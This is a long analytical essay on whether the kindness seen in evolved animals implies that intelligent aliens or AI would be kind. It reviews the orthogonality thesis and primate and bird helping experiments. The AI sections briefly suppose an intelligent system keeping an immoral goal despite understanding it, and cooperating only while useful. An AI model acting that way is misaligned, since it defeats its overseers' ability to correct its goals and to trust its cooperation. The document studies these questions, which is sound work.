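# Selection effects in inferring the nature of all minds from evolved ones

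## The inference from evolved minds to all minds

Before computers, every mind that anyone could study belonged to an animal, and all animals descend from one ancestor on one planet. Several of the most intelligent, humans above all, live in groups, look after one another's young and sometimes help strangers. From this, some scientists and philosophers infer that intelligence and concern for others tend to go together, so an intelligent alien or a very capable machine would probably be at least somewhat kind. The strength of this inference depends partly on what animals are like and partly on how the known minds were sampled. A selection effect is a distortion caused by the way a sample reached the people studying it. Such a distortion could easily arise here, because the known minds all evolved on Earth and the people studying them are products of the same history.

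The idea also appears in the foreword to Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014), a collection of essays on whether aliens would be kind. Its writer, the astronomer Frank Drake, was a pioneer of the search for signals from other civilisations. Drake found altruism almost everywhere among complex animals, in wolves, birds, monkeys and marine mammals, and wondered why other worlds should differ. He also argued from geometry that a planet big enough to hold an atmosphere is round and so has a finite surface, where creatures compete for resources, which drives evolution and, at some point, altruism. But a page earlier he warned against drawing conclusions about anything complicated from "a sample of one", since humans are the only species he counted as intelligent in the relevant sense.

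Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar idea by different reasoning. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that empathy emerges because brains model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, since that is the efficient way to do it. For this reason, he thought an AI that cares about all sentient life might be easier to build than one that cares about humans alone. The blog post *We Are Nowhere Near AGI. That's Bad for Animal Rights* goes further, arguing that AI will become more empathic as it becomes smarter because humans and other animals seem to have become intelligent through empathy.

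### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. The known intelligent species have prosocial drives.
2. This pattern is no accident. Something about intelligence, or about the way intelligence comes into existence, produces it.
3. So intelligence tends to bring prosocial drives wherever it arises.

People who accept the second premise do so for different reasons. Some place the cause in the circumstances of evolution. Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, expect intelligent organisms to face similar physical and social challenges wherever they evolve. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, thinks natural selection leads almost inevitably to social behaviour, then to language and technology (and perhaps to violence as a condition of large-scale cooperation).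 Sutskever's suggestion places the cause in how intelligence itself works. If the cause is circumstance, the conclusion covers only minds that met similar circumstances, whereas a fact about how any efficient mind models others would cover machines too. Either way, the step to "wherever it arises" needs an assumption that people seldom state, that whatever linked the two things on Earth also operates where the new mind comes from.

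People have also drawn much gloomier generalisations from the same animals. Douglas Raybeck, in another chapter of Vakoch's collection, reasoned from predators and prey on Earth that intelligent predators would regard outsiders as food, and that even non-predators would be more Machiavellian than altruistic among themselves. *The Selfish Machine* disputes the worry that AI systems will develop selfishness and a hunger for dominance as evolved creatures did. Anyone who generalises from evolved minds therefore has to explain why kindness should carry over and aggression should not, or accept that both do.

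### Intelligence and prosocial drive

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, plan and solve new problems across many settings. Researchers can't measure this directly in a crow or a dolphin, so they rely on proxies such as brain size or performance on a particular test. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses a similar definition, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and deliberately leaves good values out of it. He illustrates this with an imaginary man borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be a superb planner, and so highly intelligent.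 If intelligence were defined to include good values, the two would always go together by definition, and there would be no point in studying animals to find out whether they do.

A prosocial drive is a motive to benefit others for its own sake, but observers see only behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from very different motives. A colleague who covers your shifts may be fond of you or may want favours in return, and you might not find out which until you are about to leave the company and can no longer return them. Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the ability to cooperate helps an agent with almost any goal, so a clever agent would acquire it, and would drop cooperation as soon as it stopped being useful. Agents can also cooperate closely with very little general goodwill. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses an old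 science fiction idea, aliens with family ties like those of ants, who could work together very well without the broad sense of friendship and reciprocity that served human ancestors.

Motives are easy to confuse with evolutionary causes here. Drake's observation that altruism enhances survival explains why the behaviour spread, but not what a mother bird wants when she drives a hawk from the nest. She may simply care about the chicks, even if such behaviour helped her ancestors' genes spread, or she may be acting on reflex, without any concern. Better evidence about motives comes from help that continues when the helper stands to gain nothing, for instance when the recipient is a stranger who will never be able to repay it.

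### Four strengths of the claim

The conclusion of the argument is that intelligence and prosocial drives tend to go together in minds generally, not only in those on Earth. We can call this the coupling claim. People defend it, or similar claims, at four levels of strength.

The most modest version is that, among Earth's species, the more intelligent ones tend to have stronger prosocial drives. A zoologist could establish this *Earth claim* without claiming anything about aliens.

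The *evolved-minds claim* extends the pattern to minds that evolve anywhere. In a fable in *Orthogonality*, also on If Anyone Builds It, a bird tells another that she can imagine love or friendship arising in quite a few evolved species. She is less hopeful about a machine that such a species might build, because building a machine is so unlike evolution. Bostrom similarly writes that a member of an intelligent social species might well show loyalty to its group or resent free-riders, while an artificial mind need not care about such things at all.

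Supporters of the *all-minds claim* expect the tendency in minds made by any process, including engineering. Sutskever's account of empathy would support this if it held for efficient minds in general. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* supports the claim on different grounds, arguing that complex adaptive systems tend to settle into cooperation, though it applies this argument to descendants of today's language models and grants that exceptions are logically possible.

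The *necessity claim* is that no mind can be highly intelligent and lack concern for others. Morari, in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, holds that ethical thinking is part of intelligence, and that a superintelligent machine devoted only to making paperclips is therefore a contradiction. The philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose argument Armstrong mentions, reached a similar conclusion earlier. He argued that consistency alone commits every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others.

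### The orthogonality thesis

The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent, whether brilliant or dim, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake and not as a means. The name comes from picturing a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent might sit at nearly any point. Bostrom's reasoning is that a search for good plans can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an agent that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

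One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and that these would move it to act. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume's view, however, since an agent could recognise a moral truth and still have another desire strong enough to override it. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, adds a reason why such an agent would usually keep its goal. If you want your football team to win, coming to support the other side would make that less likely, so your present goal gives you a reason not to change it. In most situations, an intelligent system with an immoral goal has the same kind of reason to keep it, even if it fully understands that the goal is immoral.

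Armstrong gives the longest defence. He first narrows the thesis to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He starts with AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with similar powers designing a smaller one that could work in the real world and pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal, this designer would fail, a human society with a million years to work on the problem would fail, and no training or evolution could ever produce an efficient mind with that goal. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe.

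He then turns to machines that people might build. Human beings already include saints and serial killers, and a machine of human ability could presumably have any goal that a person has had. Armstrong argues that machines far beyond human ability would all drift towards one set of goals only if designers who foresaw the drift tried to prevent it and failed. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that does nothing except answer questions accurately. Anyone who had one could connect it to a less intelligent agent with any goal they liked, and the pair would form a superintelligence with that goal. For buildable machines, Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. This is weaker than the thesis itself, which he does not claim to have proved for such machines.

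If this defence works, the necessity claim is false, but the other three strengths could still be true because they concern what tends to happen. Height is a useful clue to weight because tall people tend to be heavier than short people, even though a tall person can be light. Dung mentions a similar pattern, which he credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. However solid that pattern is, it cannot refute a thesis about possibility, since a single exception shows that a great scientist can support the Nazis, but it would count against the view that intelligence tells you nothing about a person's values.

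Many people seem to read the orthogonality thesis as saying that intelligence and motivation are almost entirely independent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes that claim from two others, that unfriendly AI is possible and that there is a substantial chance of it. In a small poll of people in the effective altruism movement, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The independence reading contradicts the all-minds claim, and correlations between intelligence and goals can weaken that reading, but giving it up would not by itself make kindness likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* rejects independence and predicts that competition among self-improving agents will favour those that value intelligence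 itself, with no guarantee that they will suit humans. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that real intelligence can separate knowledge from values at all.

### How evidence bears on what is likely

How far a correlation should shift an opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose you pass an unfamiliar restaurant on a Tuesday evening and every table is taken. Say that good restaurants fill up on 60% of Tuesdays and mediocre ones on 20%. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. You then multiply your earlier odds by this ratio. If you had thought good and mediocre equally likely, your odds that the restaurant is good should now be 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If you had started at 1 to 9, they should now be 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

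Then you learn that a trade fair has filled every restaurant in town. The room would have been full whatever the food was like, so the ratio falls to 1 and you have learned nothing about the cooking. Selection effects weaken evidence in the same way, by making it probable even if the favoured hypothesis is false. If the coupling claim were true, we would expect to see clever, helpful animals. It is harder to estimate how probable those animals would be if the claim were false.

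### Four ways a sample misleads

A sample can be too small to support a general conclusion. If the only two people you have met from a town are both left-handed, that tells you little about the town. Drake had this worry about humans as the single example. The remedy, where one exists, is to find more cases.

More cases add little evidence if they are copies of one another. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report provide roughly as much evidence as one, and any error in the report appears in all ten. Related species can likewise share a trait because they inherited it from the same ancestor, so a count of species can overstate the evidence. In statistics, the effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the actual sample.

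Sometimes the way observations are made filters the sample. An online poll that asks people whether they have internet access will find that everybody does, however many people reply. Armstrong gives a milder example in a footnote. Biographies of famous people show a huge range of human motives, but that range is already narrowed because the subjects generally had to be people whom their society allowed to become prominent. People who study minds are themselves part of the sample, and there are competing rules for reasoning about this. The main ones are the Self-Sampling Assumption, on which one reasons as if one were a random member of some class of observers, and the Self-Indication Assumption, on which one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers.

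A sample can also come from the wrong population. Accurate records of every flat sold in London last year would still mislead someone budgeting for a flat in Leeds. Bostrom suspects that the minds we know are a similarly poor guide to minds in general. He says that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the common origin of known minds could support opposite conclusions. A different process might produce intelligence with quite different motives. Or perhaps only the process that produced known minds, or a close imitation of it, can produce intelligence, in which case evolved minds would be the right population to sample.

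## Experiments on whether cleverer animals help more

The Earth claim is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can compare existing species. If the more intelligent ones tend to have stronger prosocial drives, they should be more willing to feed a companion when they lose little by it. Over the past twenty years, researchers have given monkeys, apes, crows, parrots, dogs and rats the chance to do this, mostly in one of two tests.

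### How the tests work

In the *prosocial choice task*, an animal chooses between two trays. Pulling one brings a piece of food to the animal and another to its partner, while pulling the other feeds the animal alone. The animal gets the same food for the same effort either way, so even a mild concern for its partner should make it favour the shared tray. A preference for trays with more food might have the same effect, so experimenters add control trials in which nobody can collect the second piece, and compare how often the animal picks the shared tray in each condition. In some versions the animal chooses by handing over a token, which is harder because it has to remember which option each token stands for.

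A result from this task means little unless the animal understands what the trays do. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* by first letting each bonobo reach both ends of the trays, so that it got two grape halves if it chose the shared tray and only one if it chose the other. Bonobos that picked the tray with two halves in eight out of ten consecutive trials went on to the main experiment.

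The *group service paradigm* is simpler. It uses only one piece of food, and the animals stay in their usual group. A board stands outside the cage, with a handle at one end and a food bowl at the other. An animal can bring the bowl within reach of its companions by pulling the handle and holding it. The puller cannot reach the bowl, and the board slides back when it lets go, so it does a little work and gets no food.

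In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) compared primates by running this test in five phases. They first let the animals get used to the apparatus. They then fixed the board within reach and put out 35 pieces of food one at a time, recording how evenly the group shared them as a measure of social tolerance. In the third phase, each animal learned to pull the handle and take food placed right next to it, and had to succeed seven times. The experimenters then moved the food out of the puller's reach and ran five sessions of 70 trials, alternating with five control sessions in which they touched the bowl with a stick but left it empty. An animal that pulled just as often for an empty bowl was probably playing with the handle. Every few trials, they put food beside the handle again to check that the animals still wanted food.

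The last phase tested whether animals pulled because they couldn't resist the sight of food. The experimenters put a fine mesh in front of the bowl so that the animals could see the food but not take it. An animal that pulled on impulse should keep pulling, but one that pulled to feed the others should gradually stop. Only groups still delivering food in more than 40% of trials needed this check. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which a companion got the food, counting only pullers that had pulled significantly more often with food in the bowl than without.

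### Primates

Burkart and colleagues tested 24 groups from 15 species to explain differences in proactive prosociality, which is help that nobody has asked for. The subjects included lemurs, monkeys, gibbons, chimpanzees and three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. One hypothesis was that such help depends on cognitive ability, for which they used brain size as a proxy. They also tested a proxy for self-control (whether a species' groups regularly split up and re-form), tolerance around food, cooperative hunting, strong bonds (between males, between females or between mates), and allomaternal care, meaning care of infants by anyone other than the mother.

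Allomaternal care fitted the data much better than the other explanations. Each explanation had its own statistical model, scored on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. With humans excluded, the brain-size model scored 19.9 points worse than the allomaternal-care model, and the best of the rivals, bonds between mates, scored 16 points worse. Since the brain-size and allomaternal-care models each have a single predictor, the 19.9-point gap gives a likelihood ratio of e^(19.9/2), or about 21,000, in favour of allomaternal care. The evidence is weaker than that ratio suggests, because both models are lines fitted to the same 14 points and three of the high-scoring species are close relatives.

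Those three are marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys whose fathers and older offspring help to carry and feed the infants. They fit the Earth claim poorly. *To Merge or not*, a 2026 paper on how primates act together, ranks humans first in general cooperativeness, followed by marmosets, capuchin monkeys and macaques. By brain size, humans still come first, but marmosets come last. In Burkart and colleagues' data, nonhuman species with bigger brains helped slightly less when brain size was considered alone, but this effect disappeared in models that also included shared care.

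The children's score was less than one standard deviation from the line for the other primates, about what one would expect of a primate that shares so much child care. Burkart and colleagues infer that human ancestors became helpful when they began to raise children together. More speculatively, they suggest that this new motive transformed the cognitive skills that apes already had and so led towards language and teaching. If they are right, kindness in the human line came from shared child care rather than from intelligence, and then helped an already clever ape to become much cleverer. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, reply that shared care does not particularly favour the evolution of intelligence. Help with the young frees up energy, but a species could as easily use it to have more offspring, as marmosets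 and tamarins apparently did.

Bonobos are useful for testing a different idea, that animals more closely related to humans help more. They and chimpanzees are our nearest living relatives, and bonobos are reputed to be the gentler of the two. Verspeek and colleagues gave both tests to a group of 13 bonobos in a Belgian zoo. In the choice task, the seven that had passed the initial check picked the shared tray in 53% of trials when a companion could benefit and in 49% when a plexiglass panel kept everyone out, a difference well within chance. Whether the shared tray was on the top or bottom affected their choices much more.

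The group service results were similar. The ten bonobos that had learned to work the handle pulled it in 29% of test trials and 1% of control trials, but they usually let go before anyone could take the grape. Companions got 8 grapes in 350 trials, all from one adolescent female and two young males, none from adults. The chimpanzees in the 2014 study delivered food in about 12% of their last trials. Verspeek and colleagues could not run the phase with blocked food, so they could not rule out that the young bonobos were pulling on impulse. They also note that earlier experiments finding more generosity had mostly used young bonobos.

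### Crows and parrots

Primates are poorly suited to testing the effect of shared care, since only humans and the marmoset family raise young with extra helpers. About 40% of species in the corvid family, which includes crows, ravens, jays and magpies, raise young this way. Corvids also have roughly as many neurons as many primates. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, gave the group service test to 72 birds in 11 groups from eight species, using a seesaw. A bird that landed on one perch tipped food within reach of a second perch, and had to stay there until another bird came to take it. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, used the same device with 39 parrots from four species, and 32 of the birds took part in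 the main test.

The table gives the percentage of food each group delivered in the last two sessions. The corvid figures include only deliveries by birds that landed more often in the test than in both controls, while the parrot figures include deliveries by every bird, which probably makes the parrots look somewhat more generous.

| Species | Extra helpers raise young | Nesting | Food delivered |
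|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colonial | 98% and 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | Territorial | 57% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | Territorial | 70% and 0% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Colonial | 33% |
| Common raven | No | Territorial | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | Territorial | 16% |
| Rook | No | Colonial | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | Territorial | 0% and 0% |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | Territorial | 98% |
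| Blue-headed macaw | No | Territorial | 94% |
| Galah | No | Colonial | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | Territorial | 25% |

Horn and colleagues analysed landings on the perch instead of deliveries, because a willing bird could fail to deliver if no other bird came to collect. Birds from the two cooperatively breeding species landed more often, mainly because of the females. Among males, landings were instead linked to colonial nesting, in which several pairs breed close together and must tolerate their neighbours.

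These results are fragile. Cooperative breeding lost much of its importance when the large-billed crows were left out of the analysis. Without the jackdaws, a model with no predictors was among the best. Only 12 birds passed both controls, and among them, those from cooperative breeders landed about as often as the rest. A bird could pass only by landing often, so a difference there would be hard to detect. The 70% in one group of New Caledonian crows came almost entirely from a single young bird.

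Among the parrots, the eclectus was the only cooperative breeder and had the highest score. In the wild, several males bring food to each breeding female, and males also did much of the work in the experiment. All the eclectus deliveries began before another bird was waiting at the food. But the difference in landings between the eclectus and the other species did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with only one group of five eclectus, no analysis can separate the effect of cooperative breeding from anything else unusual about those birds. The territorial parrots landed more often than the colonial galahs, which is the opposite of the pattern in corvids. Brucks and colleagues describe their support for the shared-care explanation as cautious, which seems right.

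Four of the parrots, two galahs and two eclectus, also worked out that stepping on the perch repeatedly ended the control trials early and brought on the next trial in which they could feed themselves. Excluding these birds cut the eclectus parrots' deliveries across all sessions from 99% of trials to 49%, although the comparisons between species reportedly came out much the same. An intelligent animal can evidently score highly for helpfulness by trying to get food for itself.

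### What helping tracks

These experiments give the Earth claim little support. Only the primate comparison tested a proxy for intelligence, brain size, and species with larger brains tended to help slightly less. The bird studies did not include cognitive ability as a predictor, but their results do not suggest that it had an effect. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think that the corvids with low scores are less intelligent than the others, and the African grey, probably the parrot best known for learning, delivered the least food of the four parrot species.

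How closely a species is related to humans predicts helping no better than cleverness does. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016) reviewed the experiments done by then in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* and found no clear link between how closely a species is related to us and how readily it helps. The later bonobo results fit that conclusion.

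How a species lives is a better guide, although shared care of young is only part of it. Macaws and galahs delivered plenty of food without it, and so did a group of Japanese macaques, which have a steep dominance hierarchy and don't breed cooperatively. Captive Japanese macaques had scored 0% in earlier group service tests. *Prosociality in a despotic society* (Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test in a semi-free-ranging group of more than 170, where 25 animals chose to take part. They pressed the handle in 88% of test trials, against 36% with no food and 35% with the food blocked. Counting only the nine animals classed as prosocial, companions got food in 68.8% of trials. The standard for that label was fairly loose, since only three macaques pressed significantly more often in the test than in both controls. Even so, groups of one species, with the same brains,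 ranged from giving no help to giving more than most species in the 2014 study.

One explanation is that animals help those they depend on. In a macaque society with a strict hierarchy, a monkey needs relatives and allies to keep its place. *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* (Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six macaque species, giving 96 animals the group service test and 102 a task in which two monkeys had to pull the ends of a string at the same time. Pairs in stricter societies cooperated more successfully, but only 32% of possible pairs ever cooperated in the strictest societies, compared with 89% in the most relaxed. Relatives, pairs that tolerated each other and pairs identified as prosocial in the group service test were more likely to cooperate. This kind of help goes to particular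 partners, so it is quite different from the goodwill towards strangers that people hope to find in an alien or a machine.

Other kinds of help support the Earth claim better. The group service test is kept easy so that small-brained monkeys can take part, which means it leaves out help that only a clever animal could give. To fetch a tool for someone, for example, an animal has to work out what they are trying to do. Verspeek and colleagues note that reliable help of this kind has been found only in animals that are good at taking another's perspective, such as great apes, dolphins and elephants. Chimpanzees have handed objects to people and other chimpanzees who were struggling to reach them, particularly when the one in need made clear what it wanted. Intelligence may well let an animal help in more ways, but this evidence doesn't show that intelligence makes the animal want to help.

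### Problems of measurement

Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found flaws that could make animals look either less or more helpful than they are. Some animals may not understand the task. In one choice experiment, chimpanzees could walk round and collect the partner's food themselves, yet they chose the tray that delivered it in only 58% of trials, so their apparent indifference to a partner may have been confusion. More training helps with this, but an animal that has earned food for weeks by pulling a particular tray may keep pulling that tray out of habit when the food goes to someone else.

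An animal may also pay no attention to what its partner gets, or treat any visible food as something to compete for. In one token experiment, where paper wrapping hid the food, chimpanzees were unusually generous, but they may just have learned to associate the rustling paper with being fed. Seating can matter too. A macaque that likes to sit beside its friend will tend to pull the nearer rope, and if that rope feeds the friend, the monkey looks generous.

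Many animals are more active around food simply because another animal is present, so an empty cage next door is a weaker control than a partner that is present but can't reach the food. Few choice experiments had used the stronger control by 2016. In one that did, chimpanzees picked the generous option just as often when the partner couldn't benefit as when it could.

In the group service test, Burkart and colleagues always ran the blocked-food phase last, so the animals may have pulled less in that phase because they were bored. Later teams checked for this by repeating the ordinary test at the end. The Japanese macaques went back to pressing the handle in 85% of trials, close to their earlier rate, so boredom is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

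Even perfect controls can show only that an animal pulls because someone else will get the food, not why it wants that. Horn and colleagues suggest that male corvids may give food to advertise their status, and that breeding females may give it to keep useful helpers from leaving. These could explain only why the behaviour evolved, with real concern as the immediate motive, or the birds could want something for themselves. In a well-known experiment, rats learned to free a cage-mate from a narrow tube, which the experimenters took as a sign of empathy. When another team arranged for the freed rat to end up in a separate compartment, untrained rats were much slower to open the door. Perhaps the rats in the first experiment had wanted company. Ants also free trapped nest-mates, and the biologists who discovered this made no claims about empathy.

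In *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, Kopp and colleagues (2024) set a sensible minimum standard: a transfer should not count as help if the animal also makes it when nobody is there to receive it. Capuchin monkeys failed this standard in a study where they could pass tokens to a neighbour, who could exchange them for food. They also passed tokens into the neighbour's compartment when it was empty, as long as they could see the exchange machine.

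### Agreement between tests

One reply is that different tests have different flaws, so a result that appears in several tests is hard to blame on any one flaw. Critics had suggested that apes fail the prosocial choice task because they have to keep track of too many pieces of food. The group service test uses only one piece, and the adult bonobos still gave nothing. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues also describe a study that gave both a tray task and a token task to chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and two kinds of monkey, and found no prosocial choices in either task. By contrast, *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (2020) cites evidence that adult marmosets help unprompted both in pairs and in the group test. Burkart and colleagues wrote that agreement across several tests would make them more confident in their conclusion.

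The reply is sound where the tests agree, but they often don't. Carrion crows did well at group service after showing no sign of generosity in a token task. In an earlier experiment, African greys readily passed tokens to a partner and blue-headed macaws did not, but in group service the result was reversed. Cotton-top tamarins belong to the family with the highest scores in the 2014 comparison, yet in another study they did not give food even to their long-term mates. And because nearly all these tests involve food, agreement between them cannot rule out a problem with using food. Wild bonobos do share food, though mostly by letting others take from a large supply, and an ape may compete over a single grape half even if it would be more generous with other things.

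### Few species and captive groups

Researchers have systematically compared four of the world's 358 parrot species on the group service test, using one group of each. In the primate study, 11 of the 15 species also had only one group, so each of those species provided one independent observation, however many animals were in the group. A species' score can therefore depend on which animals were in the group tested. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, examined 49 marmosets and found that groups with more female helpers were less prosocial. Marmosets from a zoo that kept a different mix of sexes might have scored noticeably differently.

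Captivity also changes the animals' circumstances. Brucks and colleagues suspect that their parrots, which were well fed, landed on the perch partly because they had little else to do. Zoos decide which animals live together, which restricts whom each can help. Thornton and colleagues question whether the behaviour in these tests has much to do with shared care. In the wild, marmosets and tamarins give food almost entirely to the young, usually after begging and often with some resistance, whereas the experiments mostly measure unprompted gifts between adults. They also object that the term "allomaternal care" groups fathers with other helpers, even though it is common for male birds to feed their own chicks and this needs no special explanation.

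The choice of species also limits the conclusions. *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?* (2025) points out that nobody yet knows how common prosocial behaviour is among animals. Researchers have mostly tested species that live in groups and do well in captivity, so they can say little about what an intelligent but solitary animal would do. None of the four comparisons includes an octopus, or even a dolphin or an elephant.

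## Correlations between brain size, social life and cooperation

Feeding experiments have covered only a few dozen species, but brain measurements and field records exist for many more, including well over a hundred primates. These larger datasets might show a tendency for cleverer species to be more sociable, even if the experiments missed it. The best-known reason to expect this tendency is the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in groups.

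### The social brain hypothesis

Large brains need explaining because they use so much energy. *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (Dunbar, 1998) notes that the adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. The traditional explanation was that a bigger brain helped an animal find food, perhaps by remembering where fruit ripens or working out how to get termites from a mound. Dunbar thought that dealing with other animals was a harder problem. A monkey does better if it knows who is allied with whom, and the number of possible pairs rises from 10 in a group of five to 1,225 in a group of fifty.

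Dunbar first tested the link between brain size and group size in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), which compared group size and several ecological variables with the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain most associated with reasoning. His preferred measure was the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. In the 1998 version of the analysis, which used 24 species of monkeys and apes (humans included) and allowed for shared ancestry, this ratio accounted for about 40% of the variation in group size. On the fitted line, a species with a 10% higher ratio would live in groups about 44% larger. The share of fruit in the diet, the size of the home range and the difficulty of extracting food showed no such relationship. Extending the line to humans gives a group of about 150, now known as Dunbar's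 number.

In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) describe a two-step process. Predators make living in a group safer than living alone, and a large brain then helps the animals hold the group together. If some need to keep feeding while others want to rest, the group will drift apart unless some of them give way, so each animal must be able to resist doing what it wants at that moment.

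### From living in groups to helping

This account does not require an animal to care about its companions. Dunbar and Shultz describe primate groups as a passive defence against predators, to which no member has to contribute anything. A monkey that waits for the others may do so only because it is safer in a crowd. We can infer very little from group size about how an animal treats its companions.

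Group life also rewards deception and rivalry, and some of Dunbar's evidence concerns both. An early name for the idea was the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. Primates with larger neocortices deceive one another more often, even after allowing for how much researchers have studied each species. In these species, high rank also gives males less of a mating advantage, probably because low-ranking males compete by forming coalitions or appealing to females directly. Species with larger neocortices also tend to have larger grooming cliques, whose members defend one another when attacked. This help goes to allies and is often directed against other animals.

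*Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) provides a good, though unintended, test of whether "social" can stand in for "prosocial". Shultz and Dunbar recorded whether each of 129 primate species showed 11 kinds of behaviour, averaged the results within 68 genera, and found two clusters of behaviours that tended to occur together. One contained deception, coalitions, policing of other animals' fights, tool use, innovation, social learning and extracting hidden food. The other contained care by fathers, care by other helpers, cooperative breeding and joint defence of the range.

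Genera with larger brains scored higher on the cluster that includes deception and lower on the one that includes shared care. The second relationship was statistically significant for brain volume alone (p = 0.013) but not once body size was in the model (p = 0.067), and Shultz and Dunbar treat it as no association in their discussion. The first cluster isn't purely selfish, since it also includes policing and coalitions, which can benefit others. Still, looking after another animal's young is probably the closest sign of prosocial drive in these data, and it did not increase with brain size. The small-brained marmosets and tamarins that did so well in the feeding experiments fit this pattern.

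### Diet against company

Researchers also dispute whether brain size correlates with social life at all. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien describes coming to doubt this as a doctoral student. She had found one study in which monogamous primates had the largest brains and another in which the largest brains were in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both results were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. If either result can count as support, the hypothesis needs a clearer definition of social complexity before anyone can test it.

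DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham (2017) then studied more than 140 species and found that body size and diet predicted brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. DeCasien suggests this might be because fruit is harder to find than leaves, so eating it may demand more intelligence, and because it supplies more energy, which may support a bigger brain. A later field test counts against the first explanation. Discover's *Bigger Brains Don’t Make for Better Foragers* reports that capuchins and spider monkeys took no more efficient routes between fruiting trees than smaller-brained mammals did.

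Results also depend on which field data are used. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton ran the same analysis on two datasets on primate behaviour, using the same brain measurements for both. Home range predicted larger brains in both datasets, but being active by day did so in only one. When they restricted both datasets to the same species, the significant predictor was diet in one and home range in the other. Group size appeared in only two of the seven best models for the full datasets. But when they kept only the species in the older collection of brain measurements that Dunbar had used, the best model for each dataset included group size. Dunbar's original finding may therefore have depended partly on which primates' brains anatomists had measured.

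### A model with both

In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) thought the statistical model was part of the problem. Most earlier studies had assumed, in effect, that a species' brain size adapts immediately when its way of life changes. If adaptation is slow, a monkey species that recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a brain the size of a fruit-eater's.

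Their model lets brain size move gradually towards whatever size suits the animal's circumstances. Over a short time dt, the change in log brain size y is

dy = −α(y − θ)dt + b dx + random change

where θ is the best brain size for that diet and social system, α is the speed of adaptation, x is log body mass and b is the immediate effect of a change in body size. The time needed to cover half the distance to θ is ln(2)/α. For primates as a whole, the best estimate was 2.63 times the age of the primate family tree, or about 190 million years. This estimate is very uncertain, but it implies that most species are still far from the size that would suit them. The model therefore describes trends and can't give a target size for each way of life.

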